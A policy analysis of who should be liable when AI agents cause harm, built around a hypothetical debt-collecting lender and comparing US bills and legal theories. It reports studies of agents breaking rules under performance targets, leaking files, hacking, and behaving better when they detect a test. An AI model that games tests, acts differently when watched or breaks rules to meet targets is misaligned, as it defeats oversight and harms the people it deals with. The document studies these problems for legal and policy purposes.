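An authority could fine each company for its own failure instead of dividing one penalty between them. Shavell proved that no liability rule can give both drivers and pedestrians the right reasons to be careful and to limit how much they drive or walk, because each would have to bear the entire loss. Damages normally can't achieve this because they compensate a loss only once, but two companies can each pay a full penalty for failures that contributed to the same loss, which would give both a strong reason to test. But their combined penalties could exceed the harm, which would discourage companies from offering some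 useful agents.

Under joint and several liability, an injured person can recover the full loss from any responsible company, which can then seek contributions from the others. *AI Insight Forum* (Arnold, 2023), a statement from the Institute for Law & AI to the US Senate, recommends this rule for harm from AI. Arnold argues that the companies closest to the harm are often sued first but tend to be smaller and less able to prevent it. The rule would give a wealthy developer a reason to care how its model behaves in the products of customers that cannot pay damages. However, it would give those customers no additional reason to test, and it concerns damages rather than penalties.

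Legal scholars disagree about how much liability the developer should bear. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, Anat Lior of Drexel University argues that leading developers are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, and that deployers may deserve a share if their choices contributed to the harm. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington doubts that courts will hold AI makers strictly liable under current law, but expects negligence claims to encourage better testing, as they have in computer security. For the lender's agent, the model supports penalizing the deployer for not testing its own setup and the developer for not running tests that no customer could sensibly buy.

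### Companies that cannot pay

A penalty cannot deter a company beyond what it has to lose. If the lender has only $10 million in assets, it treats an $80 million penalty as a $10 million one. It expects to lose $0.25 million if it doesn't test, and $0.3 million if it does, on top of the $0.5 million it spends on testing. The discount doesn't help because even the reduced penalty exceeds the lender's assets.

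In this example, a lender under strict liability with a discount has enough reason to test only if its assets exceed $52 million. Under a negligence rule the threshold is $20 million, because testing removes the whole penalty. Negligence is therefore the better rule for getting poorer companies to test, and these include many of the startups that sell agents.

An authority can do better by checking whether companies have tested, before anything goes wrong. Arlen and Kraakman suggest penalizing poor monitoring separately when a company might be unable to pay for the violation itself. If an authority inspected one lender in five and imposed a $3 million fine on any that had not tested, the expected fine for skipping the tests would be $0.6 million. That exceeds the cost of testing, and a lender with $3 million in assets could pay the fine. The EU's AI Act will allow penalties of this kind against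 vendors of high-risk systems.

### Can prices and contracts correct a poor rule?

Even without a penalty, the developer has a reason to test if its customers will pay for the test. A $5 million test spread across 100 deployments costs $50,000 per deployment and prevents $0.6 million of expected harm at each one. A lender that had to pay for that harm would pay the $50,000 if it believed the test worked.

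Whether the lender would believe that depends on what it can observe. Shavell illustrates this with food poisoning in restaurants. If diners know how safe each restaurant is, they will pay more at the safer ones, and restaurants will take care even if the law never holds them liable. If diners know only the average risk, a careful restaurant cannot charge more than a careless one, and both take too little care. Lenders choosing between agents are mostly in the second position, because very few vendors publish safety evaluations of their products. Borrowers are worse off, since they cannot choose another debt collector after they fall behind on payments.

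The Coase theorem, from economics, suggests that the companies could bargain to reach a sensible arrangement whoever the law holds liable. If the lender is liable but the developer can prevent violations more cheaply, the lender would pay the developer to prevent them. This requires bargaining to be cheap and both sides to understand the risk. Herbosch argues that experiments have not adequately confirmed the theorem, and that the unpredictability of AI makes such bargains harder. In this case, the lender would also have to organize 99 other deployers or persuade them to pay their share.

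Contracts can strengthen or weaken the incentive to test that liability rules create. If the law makes the developer pay 30 percent of each penalty but an indemnity requires the lender to reimburse that share, the developer no longer saves anything by testing. Arnold therefore recommends limits on indemnities that let powerful developers pass their liability to smaller companies. A more useful contract would give the lender the vendor's test results, let the lender run its own trials, and make the vendor pay for violations that its tests should have found.

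### What experiments show about violation rates

These claims about incentives are theoretical. Shavell, Arlen and Kraakman worked out how profit-maximizing companies would respond to different rules, and the lender's figures are based on the same reasoning. Neither the theory nor the figures show that real companies would test more under a discount, that test records would triple detection, or that a developer would test less if it had an indemnity. Experiments with AI agents provide evidence for only one part of the model, the probability of a violation.

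*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) measured that probability by testing eight models on 828 cases in which an agent managed investments, gave financial advice, granted credit, or set wages or prices. The models broke a rule in 8.5 to 40.6 percent of the actions they took. When nobody asked for a violation and the agent only had a performance target, the range was 10.1 to 29.5 percent.

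A model with a low overall rate can still have a serious weakness. GLM-5 had the lowest overall rate of the eight models but the worst result on privacy, using information without authorization in 41.7 percent of those cases. A lender that chose it for its overall rate could increase the risk of leaking customer files.

An agent that refuses improper orders may still break the same rules to meet a target. None of the eight models tested exceeded a limit on risky investments when a user told them to, but two exceeded it in more than 90 percent of cases when they had only a target for returns. The lender should therefore test its agent with the recovery target it will use, as well as checking whether the agent refuses an instruction to lie.

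The agent also has to be able to reach its target lawfully. Ling and colleagues ran some agents for 30 rounds and raised their targets every ten. In the investment task, no model broke the limit in the first ten rounds. After the target rose beyond what a lawful trade could achieve, the average violation rate jumped to 87.5 percent. Agents whose targets stayed the same never broke the limit. If the lender tested its agent in January and raised the recovery target in March, it might learn very little from the January results.

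Another experiment shows why the developer's tests cannot replace the lender's. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 openly available models office tasks at seven simulated organizations. In the tasks with a rule, the agent could finish only by breaking it, for example by making a payment that lacked a required signature. Sometimes the user stated the rule in the instructions, and sometimes the agent had to find it in a company document.

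| Where the rule was | Violations without pressure to finish | Violations with pressure to finish |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In a company document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

The pressure consisted of instructions to complete the task and, if the agent stopped early, up to six automatic messages telling it to continue. Under pressure, 98.3 percent of the violations of document rules came after the rule had appeared on the agent's screen. A developer that put the rule in the instructions would have measured a violation rate of 8.5 percent and missed the much higher rate in the customer's setup.

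The rates for individual models under pressure ranged from 1.0 to 89.7 percent when the rule was in a document. These figures are not forecasts for the lender's agent, because the researchers designed every task to make the goal conflict with the rule, and most conversations with borrowers contain no such conflict. But the results suggest that a vendor's choice of model, and a lender's choice of target and instructions, can change the risk by much more than the 6 percentage points in the lender's example.

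A test that finds no violations is also weaker evidence than it may seem. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in 80 runs, but because those runs covered only 40 different scenarios, the true rate in scenarios like these could still be as high as 8.8 percent. If the lender reads 200 test messages and finds no lies, it can be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below about 1.5 percent. At 300 messages a day, a rate of 1.5 percent would mean more than four false messages daily. To rule out a rate of 0.1 percent with the same confidence, the lender would need about 3,000 test messages with no lies. Software can generate the conversations cheaply, so much of the cost would come from checking them.

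### Agents that recognize a test

A test is useful only if the agent behaves in the test as it will with real borrowers. A small experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, suggests this is becoming less certain. In one task that tempted models to cheat, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs. The rate fell to 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 percent. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

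Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to nearly matching their US counterparts within months, Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*. Neo Research, the lab behind the finding, named Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among them (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*). The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, sees a broader decline in how well people can monitor AI systems (AISI, 2026, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*).

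An agent that detects a test might behave better because it is being measured, or worse because the borrowers are fictional and nobody will get hurt. If it behaves better, the lender finds fewer faults to repair. In the example, a $0.5 million test pays for itself only if it reduces the chance of a violation by at least 2.5 percentage points. If the agent's good behavior hid so many faults that testing cut the chance only from 10 to 8 percent, the lender would save $0.4 million in expected penalties and have no financial reason to test, even with a discount.

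The liability rule affects what the lender does after such a test. Under a negligence rule, a clean result might protect the lender from liability even if the agent later lies to real borrowers. If the lender still has to pay a reduced penalty for each violation, it has a reason to make its trials realistic, launch the agent with a few borrowers at first, and read a sample of the real messages.

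## What would the proposed reforms change?

Most of the reforms proposed in Congress concern hacking, injuries or catastrophes, and most target developers. Few would change who is at fault for an invented lawsuit. None combines liability for every violation with a lower penalty for companies that tested, the rule that worked best in the incentive model. Congress had enacted none of them by early December 2026, and any bills that have not passed when its term ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse.

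### The White House view

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, argue that existing liability laws work better than new rules. Stanciuc reports that Bessent told Congress in September that AI will be safest if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". The economic argument is that a company that expects to pay for harm will look for the cheapest way to prevent it, while a regulator has to guess what that is. Many Republicans also worry that regulation would hold American companies back in competition with China, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

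The administration has also put some informal pressure on the industry. On September 29, AI executives signed a White House document that commits their companies to safe development and lists controls and audits they should adopt. President Trump called it "morally binding". On October 9, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm.

The White House is mostly right that existing law is enough to address the lender's false messages, because the FTC can already get an order against the lender. Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told senators on September 30 that the FTC's powers and state tort law could hold AI companies accountable in civil cases. But current law rarely makes the "creators" liable for a violation like this one. The vendor is at risk mainly if it knew of the problem, made false claims or counts as a service provider, and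 the developer is usually safe. Eastland expects the administration's approach to cause conflicts over who pays (*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, 2026).

The case for new legislation is stronger for hacking, because the federal statute requires an intent that no human may have had. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, and no one would be liable. Ohm made the same point by saying that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on OpenAI's incidents, they would read like an indictment that included a confession (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

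Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks existing law may reach further than this suggests. In his view, only the first company whose agents hacked someone could claim it didn't know agents could do that. Later companies' knowledge of the danger would help a prosecutor prove recklessness, and perhaps knowledge, but it would not prove that anyone intended a particular break-in.

### Extending the hacking statute

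The AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to make operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the bill on October 1, 2026, in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that they have introduced it. The federal and state attorneys general could bring cases, and Murphy said executives might go to prison, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026).

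A developer would be liable for failing to install reasonable safeguards against hacking by its agent if it knew, or had reason to know, that the agent was capable of hacking. This standard gives developers a reason to test their agents, because a developer could have had reason to know even if it never tested, and it could use test results to show that its safeguards were reasonable.

The rule for operators is less clear. *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) describes it as covering anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking. If "recklessly" describes the agent, a court would have to decide whether software can be reckless, a question the bill ought to avoid. If it describes the operator, the court could ask what the company's managers knew about the agent before they launched it. Hawley earlier described the bill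 as making users liable for reckless deployment, which supports the second reading.

Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, doubts that amending the statute would help, because such laws are supposed to be neutral about technology. A rule written for today's agents might also work poorly for later ones. But the current statute is hardly neutral in effect, since it punishes a break-in by an employee and may not punish the same break-in by software. Congress could address much of Bailey's objection by penalizing the failure to control any automated system, without mentioning AI.

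The bill would affect the lender only if its agent broke into someone else's computer, for example to find a borrower's new address. It does not cover false messages. It probably does not cover the leak either, because the agent emailed files that the lender had allowed it to open.

A separate proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would make companies criminally and civilly liable if they fail to fix known loopholes in their systems, according to Forkast. This rule would favor companies that had not looked for loopholes, unless courts also counted those a company should have found. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act has a similar name to the Hawley and Murphy bill. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) gives its full title as the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act, which suggests rules on access rather than liability for hacking.

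### Developers who pay even if they were careful

On October 7, 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The draft would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, so a claimant would not have to prove any mental state. Ohm also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

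A developer that had to pay for harm its agent caused across all its customers' businesses would have a reason to run tests that no single customer would fund. If the final text covers purely financial losses, a borrower who paid because of an invented lawsuit could sue the developer without proving that the developer did anything wrong. Regulators could still take action against the lender, as they can now.

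The obvious objection to strict liability is that the developer would pay for other companies' choices. In this case, the lender set the recovery target and gave the agent an email tool. Axios points out that responsibility is even harder to divide when a business builds an agent on an open-source model, whose developer may not know that the business exists. Defenders of strict liability can reply that a borrower cannot find out which company made the mistake, and that the developer could charge risky customers more or require them to share the cost. This reply is convincing for a developer that sells access to its model, but not for one that gives the model away.

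The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, would limit strict liability to catastrophes. Its model bill, summarized in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), applies if a model causes any of the following, in one event or over twelve months:

- the deaths of at least 100 people
- serious injuries to at least 500 people
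- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- at least $1 billion in property damage

The bill covers only general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations. Developers could not argue in their defense that a model had acted on its own, or use contracts to make other companies cover their liability. Deployers and companies that integrate the models into products would be exempt. A developer that released its model's weights would remain liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes.

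The institute compares frontier AI to blasting and storing explosives, which the law treats as abnormally dangerous even when people are careful. Petrin objects to strict liability for AI in general because AI is not inherently dangerous and its risks vary with its use. The bill's high thresholds address much of that objection, and Petrin accepts that narrow forms of strict liability may be appropriate. A harder problem is that a catastrophe could cost far more than the developer owns.

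Regulators can reduce that problem by acting before anything goes wrong. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, would require large frontier developers to follow published safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside audits, with civil penalties for noncompliance (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026). The two later introduced the FRONTIER Act, which also includes reporting and audits. On the day Trahan released the CLAIM Act, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed a separate framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Auditors checking for catastrophic risks would probably not look for false claims about lawsuits.

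### Treating AI systems as products

Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would let individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue developers in federal court over defective AI systems. It counts anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies a system as a developer, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. Both the vendor and the company that trained the model would therefore be developers. A lender that owned its agent might be one too, though most businesses only license their software.

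The mental state required for liability depends on the claim. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) quotes a provision on "failure to exercise reasonable care", a negligence standard. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) says that developers could also face strict liability. Under either standard, the vendor would want to test its agent to find defects and to show that its design was reasonable.

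The lender would have much less reason to test. A deployer would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. If the deployer did neither, and the developer is in court and solvent, the court would have to dismiss the deployer from the case. The rule might even discourage precautions, because a lender that added its own filter to block mentions of lawsuits would risk a court calling the filter a substantial modification.

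However, a deployer could be held liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. This would give the lender a reason to choose a vendor that can pay and to ask how well the vendor has tested the agent. The bill would also invalidate contract terms that unreasonably limit liability for harm caused by AI. The vendor might then be unable to rely on its $400,000 liability cap when borrowers claim compensation, but the bill would not necessarily help the lender recover a regulatory fine.

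Reason argues that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. The bill's sponsors reply, in the Senate Judiciary Committee's one-page summary, that it only holds companies accountable for their choices and does not prescribe how they must develop their systems. The bill's lenient treatment of deployers seems a more serious flaw for agents, because their behavior depends so much on the deployer's targets and permissions. Section 5 would still apply to the lender, which makes this flaw less serious.

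The Trump America AI Act, a later Senate draft from March 2026, divides responsibility more evenly. It would require both developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). If the draft's definition of harm covers the borrowers' losses, the lender's failure to test would be evidence against the lender.

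### Protection for developers that disclose or test

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. It would protect AI developers from civil suits over errors that occur when licensed professionals, such as doctors or lawyers, use their products at work. In exchange, developers would have to publish information about their models and explain the models' limits to those professionals. The protection would not cover fraud or knowing misrepresentation, according to Congress.wiki, or reckless or willful misconduct, according to NBC News.

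Lummis argues that developers face unlimited legal risk even when trained professionals are using their tools. But a doctor can't inspect a model for hidden faults, and would have to pay for errors that only the developer could have found. Supporters can answer that professionals already have to judge the tools they use, and that the required disclosures would help them do so. However, developers can only disclose faults they know about, and those who run few tests will know of few. A disclosure rule therefore does little to improve testing unless it also specifies what developers must test.

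The RISE Act would not help anyone in the lender's case, because the agent deals with borrowers directly and no licensed professional uses it. An early version of California's SB 813, from 2025, would have let a developer defend itself against claims for personal injury or property damage by showing that a state-approved private body had certified its model. The legislature did not enact that version. Its effect on testing would have depended on how strict the private bodies were, and developers would have had an incentive to choose a lenient one.

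### A crime of failing to prevent harm

Slabe proposes a new corporate offense that does not require anyone to have had a guilty mind. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a threshold and that the defendant had developed and deployed the system. Deployment would include internal use, so the offense could cover a model that escaped from a test. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence.

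Slabe's proposal is modeled on section 199 of the UK's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. Under that section, a large organization is guilty if a person associated with it commits fraud to benefit it, unless the organization proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. An AI agent is not a person, so the existing offense would not cover the lender's false messages if no human had committed fraud. The proposal replaces the associated person's crime with harm caused by the AI system.

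Slabe prefers this new offense to Diamantis's proposal to treat an algorithm's conduct as the company's own. It would make the company's precautions the central question at trial, although they have no bearing on guilt under ordinary rules of attribution. Prosecutors would also no longer need to infer a mental state from an algorithm's pattern of behavior, which could require a long and expensive investigation.

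The most serious objection is that a company could be convicted without the prosecution proving fault. Slabe cites two Supreme Court cases, *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) and *United States v. Park* (1975), in which the Court upheld convictions of executives who had not personally committed the violations. *Park* only partly supports the proposal. Under that ruling, executives could argue that they had been powerless to prevent the violation, but the government still had to prove their guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, including that they had the power to prevent it.

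Slabe replies that the company should have to produce the evidence about its own safeguards because it holds that evidence. The US Supreme Court held in *Patterson v. New York* (1977) that legislatures can sometimes require defendants to prove a defense, so the proposal is probably constitutional if Congress drafts it carefully. Slabe rejects strict criminal liability because convicting a careful company would weaken the condemnation a conviction is supposed to express.

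The offense would give companies a strong reason to test and keep records of the tests, since they would need those records at trial. It would also have the weaknesses of any negligence rule, including the risk that a court accepts a token test.

As Slabe words it, however, the offense would not cover the lender, which deployed the agent but did not develop it. It would cover the developer if releasing a model counts as deployment, and it might also cover the vendor. Congress could include the lender by writing "developed or deployed". Even then, the offense would not apply to the lender if the harm to borrowers was below the threshold.

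### Using the duties that managers already have

Petrin argues that directors' and officers' existing duties can adapt to AI, and he does not call for new ones. He says court decisions on companies' liability to outsiders can help define these duties. In those decisions, courts have looked at how the company designed, controlled or relied on its system, not at whether the AI itself did wrong. In 2024, for example, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information from the chatbot on its website.

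For the lender, this would mean that directors should know what makes a company liable for its agents and check that someone is preventing it. They would remain responsible even if they used AI for that oversight. In *ASIC v Bekier* (2026), the Federal Court of Australia accepted that directors may use AI to help understand board papers, but said they must still exercise their own judgment. A director who read only an automated summary of the agent's logs, and asked no questions about it, would be taking a risk.

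This approach has a significant weakness as a way to enforce public rules. Managers owe these duties to the company, not to borrowers, and shareholders may be slow to sue over a practice that makes money. In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, directors are liable for poor oversight only if they acted in bad faith, for instance by not trying to set up a monitoring system.

The Delaware standard still has some force. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), after contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell killed three people, the state's supreme court allowed a shareholder's suit alleging that the company's board had no system for monitoring food safety. Lawful collection is similarly central to a loan servicer's business, so a board that never asked about its agent's messages could face a comparable claim. The duty would encourage boards to ask for test results, but directors would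 rarely be liable for accepting weak ones.

Petrin expects the law to move eventually toward judging the company as a whole, with managers' personal fault playing only a marginal role. He sees a precedent in US decisions that combine the acts or mental states of several employees. The D.C. Circuit's opposition to the collective knowledge doctrine suggests that not all American courts will move in that direction.

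### Putting legal duties on the agent

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting the law impose duties directly on AI agents. Agents would become "legal actors", with duties but not necessarily rights, without having to become legal persons. Current law works differently. According to Techdirt's summary in *Ninth Circuit* (2026), that court believes an agent cannot violate hacking law, though its user might.

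The change would fill a gap in vicarious liability. To apply respondeat superior to software, a court must find that the software did something wrongful. If the law had forbidden the lender's agent to deceive borrowers, the agent itself would have committed a wrong when it sent its first false message. The law would still need a second rule to determine whether the lender, the vendor or the developer was responsible for that wrong.

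O'Keefe and colleagues mainly want companies to design agents that refuse to break the law, even when the agents' instructions or incentives favor breaking it. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which break the law for their principal when they expect to get away with it. In high-stakes settings, they would require a company to show that its agent follows the law before the company is allowed to deploy it. Their strongest example is government, where officials' legal immunities make later lawsuits a weak safeguard. They are unsure when such a requirement would be justified elsewhere and which laws it should cover, so it might never apply to a lender.

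O'Keefe and colleagues anticipate the objection that giving software duties treats it too much like a human, since an agent doesn't fear punishment and may have no mind with which to obey or defy a rule. But their argument depends on agents' ability to read laws, reason about them and try to comply. Some duties also require no mental state. For example, anyone can tell that a message about a fictitious lawsuit is false without knowing what the agent "thought". The objection is harder to answer for a crime such as fraud, because someone would still have to decide whether the agent intended to cheat.

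The experiment by Okamoto and colleagues showed that an agent can understand a rule and still break it, which supports requiring proof of compliance before deployment. But an agent that recognizes tests may obey the law only while someone is checking, in which case a license based on those tests would give false assurance.

### The lender under each proposal

The table applies the main proposals to the lender's false messages. "No change" means existing law would continue to apply, so the FTC could still get an order against the lender. The proposals that cover only hacking or catastrophes would not apply to ordinary regulatory violations.

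| Proposal | Deployer | Vendor | Developer | Effect on testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House view | No change | No change | No change | None |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (**hacking only**) | No change | No change | No change | More tests for hacking, none for false messages |
| CLAIM Act draft | No change | Liable if it counts as a developer | Liable for covered harm, even if careful | Encourages tests that benefit many customers |
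| Future of Life Institute bill (**catastrophe only**) | Exempt | Exempt as an integrator | No change | More tests for catastrophic risks only |
| Great American AI Act draft (**catastrophe only**) | No change | No change | No change | Requires audits, but not of debt collection |
| AI LEAD Act | Liable after substantial modification or intentional misuse, or in place of an insolvent or unreachable developer | Liable for a defective agent | Liable for a defective model | Strong for vendor and developer, weak for lender |
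| Trump America AI Act draft | Duty of care | Duty of care if it counts as a developer | Duty of care | Encourages deployers and developers to test |
| RISE Act | No change | No change | No change | None here |
| Offense of failing to prevent harm | Not covered unless it also developed the agent | Possibly covered above the harm threshold | Covered above the threshold if release counts as deployment | Strong, because test records support the defense |
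| Petrin's view of managers' duties | Directors risk shareholder suits over very poor oversight | Same | Same | Modest |
| Law-following AI | Could be vicariously liable for the agent's own wrong | Would have to build a law-following agent | Would have to train a suitable model | Requires proof before launch, but perhaps not for lenders |
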